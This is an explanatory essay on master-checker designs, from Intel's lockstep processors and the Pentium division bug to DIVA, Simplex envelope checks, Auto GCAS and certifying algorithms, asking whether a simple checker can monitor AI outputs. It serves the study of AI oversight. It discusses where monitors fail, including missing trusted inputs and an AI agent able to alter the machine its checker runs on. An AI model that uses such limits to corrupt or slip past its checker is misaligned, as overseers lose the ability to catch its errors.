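# Master-checker designs for monitoring AI outputs, and whether a checker can be simpler than the system it checks

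## What a master-checker design is and which faults it catches

In a master-checker design, one component, the master, does a piece of work and another, the checker, accepts or rejects the result before it takes effect. The design comes from reliability engineering for computer hardware. In the 1980s and 1990s, Intel sold processors that customers could wire together in pairs so that each pair would detect its own malfunctions. Engineers have since applied the design to aircraft, robots and network equipment, usually with a checker much smaller than the master. Some people now propose it for AI systems, whose outputs nobody can verify by inspecting how the system produced them. Whether it works for AI depends largely on which kinds of error a checker can catch, and this is easiest to see in the original hardware.

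### Two identical processors in step

Intel (1981) described an early master-checker design for its 432 family of microprocessors. Two identical processors sit in one module, receive the same inputs and carry out every operation in parallel. The master drives the module's outputs, the wires through which it affects the rest of the computer. Every clock cycle, the checker compares the master's outputs with its own results. If they differ, the module stops itself in the next cycle and notifies the rest of the system, and other processors can take over its load. Engineers call this lockstep. It doesn't slow the module down, since both processors work at the same time, and it detects bad sockets and solder joints as well as defects on the chips.

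Memory and data buses need only a few redundant bits, which travel with the data and reveal when another bit has flipped. This works because memory has to return exactly what was stored. A processor, however, changes data, and Intel thought it extremely difficult to design a code that could tell a wrong change from a right one, so the 432 used a second processor to repeat the work and check the first. This made wrong answers rarer, but it doubled the parts and, as Intel acknowledged, roughly doubled the failure rate, because a fault in either processor brings the module down.

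The Pentium, Intel's processor for high-end desktop machines and servers in the mid-1990s, had the same feature. According to Intel's 1994 datasheet, *Pentium Processor (510T60, 567T66)*, the state of one pin at reset determines whether a chip acts as master or checker. The checker stops driving nearly all its output pins and reads the master's values from them instead. If those values differ from the ones it computed internally, it signals an error. This kind of checker is a duplicate checker, a copy of the master that repeats its work and compares the results.

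When two units disagree, the comparison does not show which one is wrong, so the safe response is to stop or hand over to something else. With three units, the system can take the majority output as correct and continue without the unit that disagreed. *A Survey of Checker Architectures* (Kalayappan and Sarangi, 2013), a review of fault detection in processors, lists this kind of voting among the classical techniques.

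Agreement between the two units does not prove that their output is correct. In *Fault Tolerance for VLSI Multicomputers*, Tamir (1985) argued that duplication catches hardware errors only if the comparing circuit is free of faults and the two units never produce identical wrong outputs. To address both conditions, Tamir proposed a comparing circuit that signals its own faults and two units that perform the same function through different circuits, so that they would seldom fail in exactly the same way.

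A master-checker pair misses an error when both units give the same wrong output. Let *p* be the probability that the master gives a wrong output, and let *c* be the probability that, when it does, the checker gives the same one. The pair then misses an error with probability *p* × *c*. Suppose each unit gives a wrong output once in a million operations. If their faults are independent, *c* is at most one in a million, and the pair misses an error at most once in a trillion operations. If *c* is 1, the checker catches none of the master's errors.

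### Random faults and design faults

Whether *c* is tiny or close to 1 depends on where the fault comes from. The safety standard IEC 61508, as quoted by Lundteigen and Rausand in *Failures and Failure Classification*, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time through degradation of the hardware. Kalayappan and Sarangi give the examples of a neutron from cosmic radiation flipping a stored bit and a wire thinning over the years until it breaks. Such failures rarely hit the same place on two chips at the same moment. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. If the cause is a mistake in the design, it is a design fault, and every identical copy has it.

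Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference from 2004, draw the practical consequence. Identical channels are a reasonable defence against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. They are unsuitable for solid design faults, meaning those that recur reliably, which call for channels that different designs implement. (Even that is a partial cure, since independently written programs sometimes fail together.)

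The best-known example is in the Pentium itself. It divided numbers by a fast method that picks each digit of the quotient from a lookup table with 2,048 entries, and five entries that should have held the number 2 held 0. Ken Shirriff, who examined the circuit under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), traces the wrong entries to a mathematical mistake about the table's boundary, though Intel blamed a faulty script. About one random division in nine billion hits a bad entry, and the answer is then usually wrong only in the ninth or tenth digit. In one of the worse cases, described in *Pentium FDIV bug*, a flawed chip divides 4195835 by 3145727 and gets 1.3337 instead of 1.3338.

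In October 1994 a professor of number theory named Nicely noticed wrong results in his computations on prime numbers. The reciprocal of 824633702441 came out wrong on three Pentiums, while his older computers computed it correctly. Intel eventually replaced the flawed chips, at a cost of $475 million.

Running two flawed Pentiums in lockstep, as master and checker, would not have caught the fault. Both would have looked up the same empty table entry and reached the same wrong quotient, so the checker would have signalled no error. Adding a third and taking a majority vote would not have helped either, because all three would have produced the same wrong answer, as Nicely's three machines in effect did. Exposing the fault required computers of a different design.

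Comparing two identical chips may also catch some design faults. *Intel's $475 million error* describes how some copies of an earlier Intel chip, the 386, multiplied wrongly and unpredictably under certain conditions of temperature, voltage and clock frequency, because the layout left too little electrical margin. This was a design fault, but two such chips running side by side might well have disagreed, which would have exposed it. Avižienis and colleagues note that identical channels can cope with "elusive" design faults such as this if the system goes back to an earlier state and tries again.

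The mistakes of AI systems look much more like the division error than like a cosmic ray. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software fails systematically and that methods built around random hardware failure therefore do not carry over to AI models. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes the point exact for a trained model that no longer learns. Such a model is a fixed function *f*, so each input *x* is one that it always gets right or always gets wrong. Its probability of failure is

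$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x\,:\,f(x)\ \text{is wrong}} \Pr(x)$$

The only random element in this formula is which inputs arrive. Pai's example is a neural network that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. If the network misses the sign in some image, a second copy misses it in the same image, and *c* is 1.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently. Comparing their answers will catch some of the errors that the model makes only some of the time, but not those it makes consistently. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists a guideline to run several identical or functionally equivalent AI components in parallel, partly so that they can cross-validate one another. This is sensible protection against a crashed server or damaged memory,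 but it is no better than Nicely's three Pentiums if training has built the same misjudgement into every copy.

### The smaller checker

The small checker in today's discussion of AI is a later design than the identical pair. It tests whether the output has some property that a good output must have, rather than redoing the master's work. Kalayappan and Sarangi illustrate the difference with a program that finds a root of a quadratic equation. A duplicate checker would repeat every instruction, while the simpler check would put the root back into the equation and see whether the result is zero. This substitution would expose a design fault in the solver because it does not rely on the solver's method. Hardware engineers have used a similar approach to build processor checkers that are smaller than the master.

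This design has several relatives:

- A watchdog is a timer that restarts a system when the system stops sending a regular sign of life.
- In a command and monitor pair, familiar from aircraft controls, one channel steers a device while another works out what the command should be and cuts off the steering channel if the two diverge.
- In a doer and checker pair, a complicated component proposes actions and a simpler one, built to a stricter standard, blocks the unsafe ones.

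Aviation engineers often call this last pattern runtime assurance. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes high-assurance monitors that receive trusted inputs and observe a function too complex to approve through the usual process. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) describes a close variant, the simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between a high-performance channel and a safe one.

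A checker that is simpler than the system it checks needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the property an acceptable output must have. A duplicate checker, as used in lockstep, doesn't need one because it only has to match the other copy's output. "The root makes the equation equal zero" is a very good specification. But specifications can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system may comply with its specification and still behave unacceptably, and that people may recognise this only from the consequences. The risk is modest for arithmetic but much larger for a request such as "give sound medical advice", which is hard to turn into anything a small program could test.

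Even with a sound specification, a checker can make two kinds of error. It can accept a bad output, which is a miss, or reject a good one, which is a false alarm. Neither error rate is very informative alone, because a checker can avoid every miss by rejecting everything and every false alarm by accepting everything.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback, meaning what happens after a rejection. In the 432, the module halted. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a design for AI in network operations in which a trusted system takes over when the AI system fails and hands back control when the AI system recovers. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a check on each action by an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf as well as answering questions. The check gives one of three verdicts: allow, require review, or deny. The fallback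 is then a person's decision or not acting. Holding back an email for an hour does little harm, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback must be able to keep it flying.

### Three meanings of "simpler"

People who want the checker to be simpler than the master may mean any of three things. The checker may need less computation for each output. It may be easier to understand and verify, small enough for people to read in full and to test thoroughly or prove correct. Or it may be unable to do the master's job or have less information than the master. People often confuse these meanings when arguing about AI, for instance by concluding that they can trust a checker because it uses a hundredth of the master's computation.

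A checker can be easier to verify than the system it checks without being less capable or needing less computation, as division shows. The Intel 486, which preceded the Pentium, used a binary version of ordinary long division and produced one bit of the quotient per clock cycle, where the Pentium's method produces two. Suppose an engineer had used long division to check the Pentium's quotients. This checker would have been much easier to understand and verify, and it would have caught the Pentium's error because it has no lookup table to get wrong. It would have taken about twice as many steps as the Pentium's method, though with less circuitry, and it could have divided any numbers that the Pentium could. A small neural network that screens the outputs of a large one is nearly the opposite case, because it needs less computation and is usually less capable but is hardly any easier for people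 to verify.

For AI, ease of understanding matters most, because people cannot understand the master's internal workings well enough to justify trust in its outputs. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* says that engineers know what each element of an AI system computes but find it virtually impossible to capture the system's overall behaviour in a mathematical model they could analyse. A second copy of the system is as opaque as the first, and a smaller trained model is opaque too.

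The appeal of a checker that people can read from end to end is that it avoids the problem. But it will probably be less capable than the master and have less information, so it may accept a bad output because it cannot detect what is wrong. Engineers disagree about whether a readable checker can guard an opaque AI system. Some think small conventional checkers can, at least for well-chosen properties. Others would require the AI system to supply evidence that is easy to check, or would settle for checkers that are themselves trained models. The most pessimistic view is that no general checker can be simpler than the system it checks.

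## The case for small engineered checkers

Engineers who favour small checkers can point to working designs. In each one, a small component that people can verify completely sits between an unverifiable component and the outside world, and the safety argument depends only on the small component. The designs differ in how much the checker can do. In a processor, it can compute the right answer itself, while in a fighter jet it has little more than a terrain map and one well-tested manoeuvre.

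### A checker inside the processor

Much of a fast processor's complexity comes from techniques that increase its speed. The processor starts instructions out of order, as soon as their inputs are ready, and guesses which way a program will branch before the answer is available. Testing can cover only a tiny part of what such a machine might do. In *DIVA*, a 1999 paper on processor design, Austin estimated that even a modest chip with 32 registers, two small on-chip memories and 300 pins could start from at least 2<sup>132,396</sup> states. Nobody could completely verify a complex modern design by mathematical proof either. Austin proposed letting the complex part make mistakes and verifying only a small checker that examines its output.

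The proposal splits the chip into a core, which is the master, and a checker. The core fetches and executes instructions as usual, then passes each finished instruction to the checker in program order, along with the inputs it used and the result it got. A result enters the program's official state (the registers and memory that later instructions rely on) only after it passes the checker.

In one of Austin's examples, an instruction computes a memory address by adding 4 to the number in a register. The register holds 16, so the result should be 20, but a fault in the core produces 12. The checker receives the inputs 16 and 4 and the result 12, and two short pipelines examine them in parallel. The computation pipeline repeats the addition with those inputs and compares its result with the core's. The communication pipeline checks the register input by reading the register again from the official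 state and comparing its value with the input received from the core.

Neither pipeline is enough alone. If the core read the wrong register and then added correctly, the computation pipeline would miss the error, and the communication pipeline cannot detect a bad sum. Together, they keep the official state correct from one step to the next. If everything already in that state is correct, the communication pipeline guarantees correct inputs, and the computation pipeline guarantees that the new result computed from them is also correct.

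In the example, the register does hold 16, but the core's sum of 12 does not match the checker's 20. The checker substitutes 20, discards everything the core did after the faulty addition (including a memory read that had already used the wrong address) and restarts the core at the next instruction. The corrected instruction completes three cycles later.

Some faults stop the core from producing anything. If a stray particle upsets the circuitry that schedules instructions, the core may wait forever for a result. Austin therefore added a watchdog timer, which restarts its countdown whenever an instruction completes. In the simulations it allowed 60 cycles, the time for a round trip to main memory. When the timer runs out, the checker fetches the next instruction itself and feeds it into its own pipelines with zeros in place of the inputs and the result. The communication pipeline detects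 and corrects the wrong inputs, the computation pipeline then corrects the result, and the instruction completes. The checker could run an entire program this way if the core failed completely, though very slowly.

The DIVA checker can be small because it checks results the core has already computed. When one instruction needs the result of another, an ordinary processor has to wait for that result or use extra circuitry to deliver it early. The checker already has the core's version of both results, so it can check both instructions at once, assuming the first result is right when it tests the second. If the first result is wrong, the check on the first instruction exposes the error, and the checker discards the second instruction whatever its own check shows. Because the checker has no dependencies to resolve, it needs no branch predictor, no scheduler and none of the core's other machinery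 for speed. It can also replace the core's fast, elaborate adder with one that carries from digit to digit, much as people add on paper. Its transistors can be large and slow, which makes them resistant to radiation and electrical noise.

A slow checker hardly slows the chip, since finished results can queue to be checked. Austin simulated nine standard benchmark programs on a processor that could start four instructions per cycle. With no added resources, the checker competed with the core for access to registers and memory, and the programs ran 3 percent slower on average and 14 percent slower in the worst case. One additional memory port cut the average slowdown to 0.1 percent, and extra register ports cut it to 0.03 percent. Making the checker's pipelines four times as long slowed the programs by another 0.8 percent. An error every thousand cycles, far more than any saleable chip would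 produce, slowed them by 2.6 percent.

These figures describe only speed, and Austin acknowledged that the area and power a checker needs would remain uncertain until someone designed a real one. Weaver and Austin designed one in 2001, and their prototype needed less than 6 percent of the area and 1.5 percent of the power of an Alpha 21264, one of the fastest commercial processors of the time. A second Alpha used as the checker would have needed about 100 percent of both.

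This checker also catches design faults such as the Pentium's, because it can use its own, simpler circuits. The idea came from an unfinished processor simulator that was full of design faults. Its developers had added a final checking stage, which masked the remaining bugs so well that people could use the simulator for performance studies before anyone had finished debugging it. Austin concluded that the core "carries no burden of correctness". Designers could leave out circuits that programs seldom use, or lower the core's voltage until errors began to appear, and let the checker correct the results.

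The DIVA checker can do everything that Austin's core can do, but more slowly. It is simpler than the core only in the sense that people can verify it. The design is hard to apply with an opaque AI system in place of the core, because people mostly want AI systems for work that no simple program can do at any speed.

### Sorting a million items

In the 2008 position paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls the general principle "using simplicity to control complexity". An engineer applies it by separating the properties a system must have from those it would be good to have. In Sha's example, a sorting program must put a list in the right order and would ideally do so quickly.

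Course slides from the University of Illinois, where Sha taught, illustrate this with an exam question. A student named Joe can write bubble sort, a slow method, without mistakes, but has only a 50 percent chance of getting the faster quick sort right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct and slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. Handing in quick sort alone gives Joe a 50 percent chance of failing, while bubble sort alone guarantees a B. Joe does better by handing in both, with a check that switches to bubble sort when quick sort has gone wrong, so that he gets either an A or a B.

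The arithmetic is very favourable for long lists. Bubble sort goes through the list again and again, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. A good fast method needs roughly *n* log₂ *n* comparisons for *n* items. Checking whether a list is in order takes a single pass that compares each item with the next. For a million items, on a computer that makes a billion comparisons a second, the approximate costs are as follows:

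| Step | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast sort | 20 million | 0.02 seconds |
| Check of the order | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| Bubble sort | 500 billion | 8 minutes |

The check costs a twentieth of the work that it checks, and a person can read the code for it in a minute.

Checking the order is not enough by itself, because a faulty program could replace every item with zero and still produce a list in perfect order. The output must also contain exactly the items that went in. Sha guarantees this with a small verified object called "permute" rather than a test. The object holds the list, and the fast program can access the list only through it. The program can rearrange items this way but can't change, add or delete them.

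The fast program might also never finish, so Sha sets a timer based on the speed the program's author promised. If the timer runs out or the list fails the check, the verified bubble sort sorts the list instead. The two programs run in separate virtual machines, so a fault in one cannot damage the other.

This system gives correctly sorted output whatever the fast component is. Sha points out that the proof would hold even if the component were a person sorting by hand. The proof doesn't show that the component is any good, however, and a poor one slows the system down. If the fast program fails once in a thousand runs and each failure requires about 500 seconds of bubble sort, the average run takes half a second longer, which makes the system about 25 times slower than it would be without failures. Sha's remedy is to replace bubble sort with a faster sorting program that engineers can formally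 verify, which would raise the guaranteed minimum speed.

### When nobody can say whether a command is right

The sorting design depends on an exact test for a correct answer, which control systems usually lack. If flight software moves the rudder by two degrees, another setting might have been as good or slightly better, and no short program can tell whether two degrees was correct. Sha argues that the checker does not need to tell, because a command of unknown quality is safe to carry out if a simple, trusted controller can still recover from the resulting state.

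Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation describes the Simplex architecture as a way to combine a simple controller with a complex one so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. The checker between them performs an envelope check, which tests whether an action keeps the system within safe limits, not whether it is the best action.

The rule can be stated exactly. Let *x* be the current state of the system, let *u* be the command that the complex controller proposes, and let *f*(*x*, *u*) be the state that will result. Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the system to safety. The checker then applies one test:

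$$\text{accept } u \quad\text{if and only if}\quad f(x,u) \in R$$

Suppose a trolley runs along a track towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At speed *v* it needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, so *R* contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away. The trolley is moving at 10 metres per second, 12 metres from the wall, and needs 10 metres to stop. Its controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. That would leave the trolley 10.99 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 10.40 metres, so the checker accepts the command. The controller then repeats the command, which would leave the trolley 9.96 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 10.82 metres. The checker rejects it and applies the brakes, and the trolley stops about 60 centimetres short of the wall.

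The safety proof is short. The system starts inside *R*. Every command that the checker accepts leaves it inside *R*, and whenever the checker rejects one, the system is still in a state that the simple controller can handle. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so that controller could be a neural network, a person or a random number generator. Sha gives the example of a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. Regulators can require that the pump be safe whatever the patient does, even though nobody can verify the patient.

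An envelope check guarantees less than the check on the sorted list. The checker would accept every command even if the trolley shuttled back and forth all day without delivering anything. The check also depends on the fallback. With weaker brakes, *R* would be smaller, and the checker would have to reject commands that are safe for a trolley with good brakes. A checker that intervenes too often may therefore need a better fallback more than a more sophisticated test. If the rails are wet and the brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed, *R* contains states from which the trolley cannot stop, and the proof no longer applies to the real trolley.

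Sha considers the Boeing 777 airliner a fine example of the principle. It has triple-triple redundancy to protect against hardware faults, meaning three flight computers with three channels each. It also has two different controllers to protect against mistakes in the control software. The normal controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for the 777 to give optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing originally developed for the 747 and had been in use for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary controller could keep it stable while the normal controller is flying it.

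Sha measures a program's complexity by the number of states that people still have to check, so a complicated program counts as simple once someone has formally verified it, as long as nobody changes it. The 747 control laws qualify because they are mature and well understood, even if they are not especially short. This standard is looser than requiring a checker that one person can read from end to end. Sha offers the 777 as an illustration and gives no figures on how often its secondary controller has had to take over. The example shows that a manufacturer could build and certify such a pair, but it is weak evidence of how many accidents the pairing prevents.

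### An override with a field record

Better evidence comes from the US military's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. It is meant to prevent crashes of undamaged aircraft whose pilots have passed out, become disoriented or focused too hard on something else. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes caused 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16.

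The master here is a human pilot, whom engineers can no more verify than they can a large neural network. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the checker locates the aircraft by satellite and inertial navigation, computes the path of an automatic recovery starting now, and compares that path with the highest ground ahead. When the recovery path is about to touch the terrain, the checker rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It does not judge whether the pilot is conscious or whether a dive makes tactical sense. In Sha's terms, *R* is the set of states from which this one recovery manoeuvre still clears the ground.

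Earlier attempts had relied on warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems and that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. All six depended on the pilot to respond, which an unconscious pilot cannot do. The systems also tended to warn too early, so pilots learned to ignore them or switched them off.

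The designers of Auto GCAS therefore took false alarms seriously. Shapiro's Air Force article *Point of Recovery* lists their three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that pilots turn off prevents none. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains how the designers decided when an intervention would count as interference. Test pilots flew towards terrain in many conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that limit and the last instant at which a full-strength recovery would clear the ground. A pilot in control of the aircraft should not mind if the system acts within this time, because such a pilot would already have pulled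 up.

According to Air Force Magazine, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, and the designers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. This gap is a large part of why such a simple checker works. Pilots who are in control almost never get close enough to trigger it, while pilots who have lost control do, so it can avoid most false alarms without missing many crashes. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it could avoid false alarms.

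Before the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups, and Shapiro reports that none failed. If those tests were representative of real use, the manoeuvre probably fails less than 0.2 percent of the time. Service on the F-16 began in September 2014, and the count of saves has risen steadily:

- Shapiro counted four by 2016, when more than 600 F-16s had the system.
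- The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020.
- A later page, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, raises this to 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.
- The highest figure is the manufacturer's. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

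Counting saves is partly a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. The F-22, another fighter, uses a simpler version that enforces a minimum altitude set by the pilot and has no terrain map. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin, following a Pentagon safety office, counted one. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered without further help. Whether that was a save depends on whether the pilot would have recovered without the alert.

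None of these tallies includes a count of false activations in service, which is an important omission because the designers worked hard to avoid them. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions adjustments after 2010 to widen the protection and make nuisance activations less likely, which suggests the engineers saw room for improvement on both, but it gives no rate for either. The often-repeated figure of 98 percent doesn't fill the gap, because Lyons and colleagues present it as a design aim for the share of past crashes the system should have been able to prevent, not as a result measured in service.

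Shapiro reports a forecast that the system would save 10 pilots over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, but Lockheed Martin's count has already passed that. The forecast may have been too cautious, or Lockheed Martin may have counted too generously. A more worrying possibility is that some pilots fly closer to the ground because they expect the system to rescue them, a form of misuse that Lyons and colleagues warned about.

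Even so, the record is good evidence that a simple override can work in the field. The people with the most information seem convinced that it does. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades to the F-16 version, and according to Aviation Week, the Navy is about to put the system on two of its aircraft types.

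### What the successes relied on

These designs all have a checker that the master cannot corrupt, a tested fallback, trusted inputs and a complete specification of the property they enforce. AI systems can often have the first two, but a checker for their outputs usually lacks trusted inputs and a complete specification.

Sha explicitly requires that the checker be protected from the master, which is why the two sorting programs run in separate virtual machines. In DIVA, the core can change the official state only through the checker. For an AI system that only produces text, ordinary engineering can provide the same protection by running the checker on a different machine. Protection is harder when an AI agent can run programs and change settings on the computer where its checker runs. Auto GCAS is an exception, since it works even though pilots can switch it off. But it works because pilots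 do not want to crash, so it offers little reassurance about AI agents.

The fallback has to work when the master has failed. Bubble sort, the 747 control laws and the five-g pull-up were all well understood before anyone relied on them, and the Air Force's 1,670 practice pull-ups tested the fallback as much as the checker. When an AI system answers questions, the simplest fallback is to withhold the answer, which is easy to test and usually does little harm. Long tasks are harder. If an AI system is halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, stopping may leave the records worse off than finishing or never starting, and there may be no simple program that can take over.

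Getting trusted inputs is a bigger obstacle. Austin assumed that error-correcting codes protect registers and memory, so the checker reads correct values, and that the checker receives a correct record of the instructions. Auto GCAS relies on its terrain map and satellite navigation. In both cases the checker has its own source of facts, whose reliability engineers can establish. A program that checks an AI system's summary of a patient's condition has no such source unless someone has examined the patient and recorded the findings in a form the program can use. Often the checker's only description of the situation is the one the AI system produced. Self-driving cars have a similar problem, because a checker that needs pedestrians' positions must get them from some form of perception.

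The specification is the hardest of the four to supply. A processor's instruction set defines the right result of every instruction, and two short conditions define a sorted list. Auto GCAS covers only one hazard, but its specification for that hazard, that the aircraft must not touch the ground, is close to complete. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum define problem complexity as the inherent complexity of the simplest version of an application that is still complete and accurate. Good engineering can remove complexity that programmers have added, but it cannot make a checker simpler than the property it has to check. Keeping an aircraft off the ground is a far simpler problem than flying a combat mission, so its checker can be small.

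Small checkers can also check some AI outputs. If an AI system draws up a hospital's staff rota, a short program can confirm that every shift has a nurse and that nobody works two shifts in a row. For most tasks people give AI systems, though, nobody can write down what makes the output acceptable without describing most of the task. A small checker can still enforce the parts of the specification that someone has stated. For example, it can test whether a recommended dose is below the drug's listed maximum, but not whether the patient needs the drug.

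## The case for making the system supply evidence that is easy to check

Anyone can confirm that a list is sorted by reading through it. Many other answers have an exact specification but include nothing that a small checker could use to verify them. Suppose a program has to divide wedding guests between two tables so that no two enemies sit together, and it answers that this is impossible. A checker that receives only that answer would have to solve the whole problem again.

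The remedy is to make the master supply a certificate, which is extra evidence that makes its answer easy to check. To show that the wedding guests can't be split between two tables without seating enemies together, the master could give a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. For example, Anna can't sit with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with David, David with Eva, or Eva with Anna. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with five people. The checker confirms that all five pairs are on the list of enemies and that the ring has an odd number of guests. Such a ring exists whenever the seating is impossible, so a master that works properly can always find one.

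Austin's processor checker benefited from results the master core had computed, but the core did no extra work to help it. Supporters of certificates want the master to do extra work so that the checker can stay small even when the master's task is very hard.

### Checking one answer at a time

Engineers who verify a program usually try to show that it is right on every input. Blum and Kannan, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), proposed checking only the answer the program has just given. Let *f* be the function that a program *P* is supposed to compute, and let *x* be the input. A program checker may run *P* on *x* and on any other inputs it chooses. Except with some tiny probability, it must then meet two conditions:

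- If *P* is correct on every input, the checker accepts *P*(*x*).
- If *P*(*x*) differs from *f*(*x*), the checker rejects it.

Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to need much less time than the fastest known way of computing *f*, not counting the time *P* takes when the checker runs it. They wanted this partly to save computation and partly because a checker that has no time to compute *f* must do something different from the program, so it is less likely to contain the same mistake.

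One of their checkers tests a program that decides whether two networks have the same pattern of links once the names of the points are ignored. Suppose the program answers that the patterns differ. The checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles the names, and runs the program again to see whether it matches the shuffled copy to the right original. If the patterns differ, a correct program succeeds every time. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue about which network the checker picked, so the program matches it to the wrong one half the time. After 20 rounds, a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected.

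In *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues surveyed programs that produce the evidence themselves. Such a program returns an answer *y* and a certificate *w*, and a simple checker *W* reads both along with the input. The checker has to satisfy one implication:

$$W(x, y, w)\ \text{accepts} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y\ \text{is a correct answer for}\ x$$

Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. A checker can confirm by division that 21 divides both numbers, but so does 7, so this doesn't show that 21 is the greatest. To show that, the program can supply a certificate, the pair of integers −3 and 7, for which −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. If the program had reported 7, no pair of integers would have worked, because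 every sum of this form is a multiple of 21.

If a valid certificate implies a correct answer, a checker that accepts only valid certificates has no misses, because nothing the master supplies can get a wrong answer accepted. If the master finds the right answer but supplies an invalid certificate, the result is a false alarm. Every error by the master therefore leads to rejection, which may be wasteful but does not mislead anyone. However, somebody first has to work out what a certificate for the problem looks like and prove the implication.

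### Testing a product of two large matrices

Sometimes a checker needs no evidence beyond the answer itself, provided it can make random choices. The standard example is a test for matrix products that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s.

Let *A* and *B* be square tables of whole numbers with *n* = 10,000 rows and columns, and suppose the master returns a table *C* as their product. *C* has 100 million entries, and the ordinary method needs 10,000 multiplications for each, or a trillion in all. A computer that does a billion multiplications a second would take about 17 minutes. Spot checks are a poor way to test the result. If a single entry is wrong, recomputing a million randomly chosen entries would take 10 seconds and have only a 1 percent chance of finding it.

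Freivalds' checker instead picks a column *r* of 10,000 random zeros and ones and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

It multiplies *B* by the column, then *A* by the resulting column, then *C* by the original column, so it never multiplies two large tables together. Each step takes 100 million multiplications, so a round takes 300 million, or 0.3 seconds.

If *C* is correct, the two sides always agree. Suppose that one entry of *C*, in row 5 and column 7, is too large by 3. The fifth number on the right is then too large by 3 whenever the seventh entry of *r* is 1, which happens half the time. With many wrong entries, the errors in a row might cancel. But take any wrong entry in that row and fix all the random choices except the one for its column. At most one of the two remaining choices can make the errors cancel, so each round still catches a wrong table at least half the time. Twenty rounds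 take 6 billion multiplications, or 6 seconds, and the probability that a wrong table passes them all is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

This bound holds for every wrong table, including one designed to deceive the checker. Unlike the miss rate of a duplicate pair, it does not depend on how the master fails. The test only requires that the master cannot predict the random choices, because a master that had access to *r* in advance could put errors into *C* that cancel out.

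Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, so engineers could use a version of this test, with an allowance for rounding, to check that a chip had multiplied correctly. The test would detect faulty hardware but not bad advice, which a language model can give even when its arithmetic is correct.

### How a proof checker works

Freivalds' test covers only one kind of problem, whereas a proof checker covers any statement that people can express in its formal language, provided the master can find a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people use software to do it. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular such system among mathematicians.

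Lean represents each statement as a type, meaning a category of objects, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. Checking a proof means working out the type of an expression and comparing it with the statement. For example, let *f* be a proof that *P* implies *Q*, and let *a* be a proof of *P*. One of Lean's rules then allows the two to be combined:

$$f : P \to Q \quad\text{and}\quad a : P \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f\,a : Q$$

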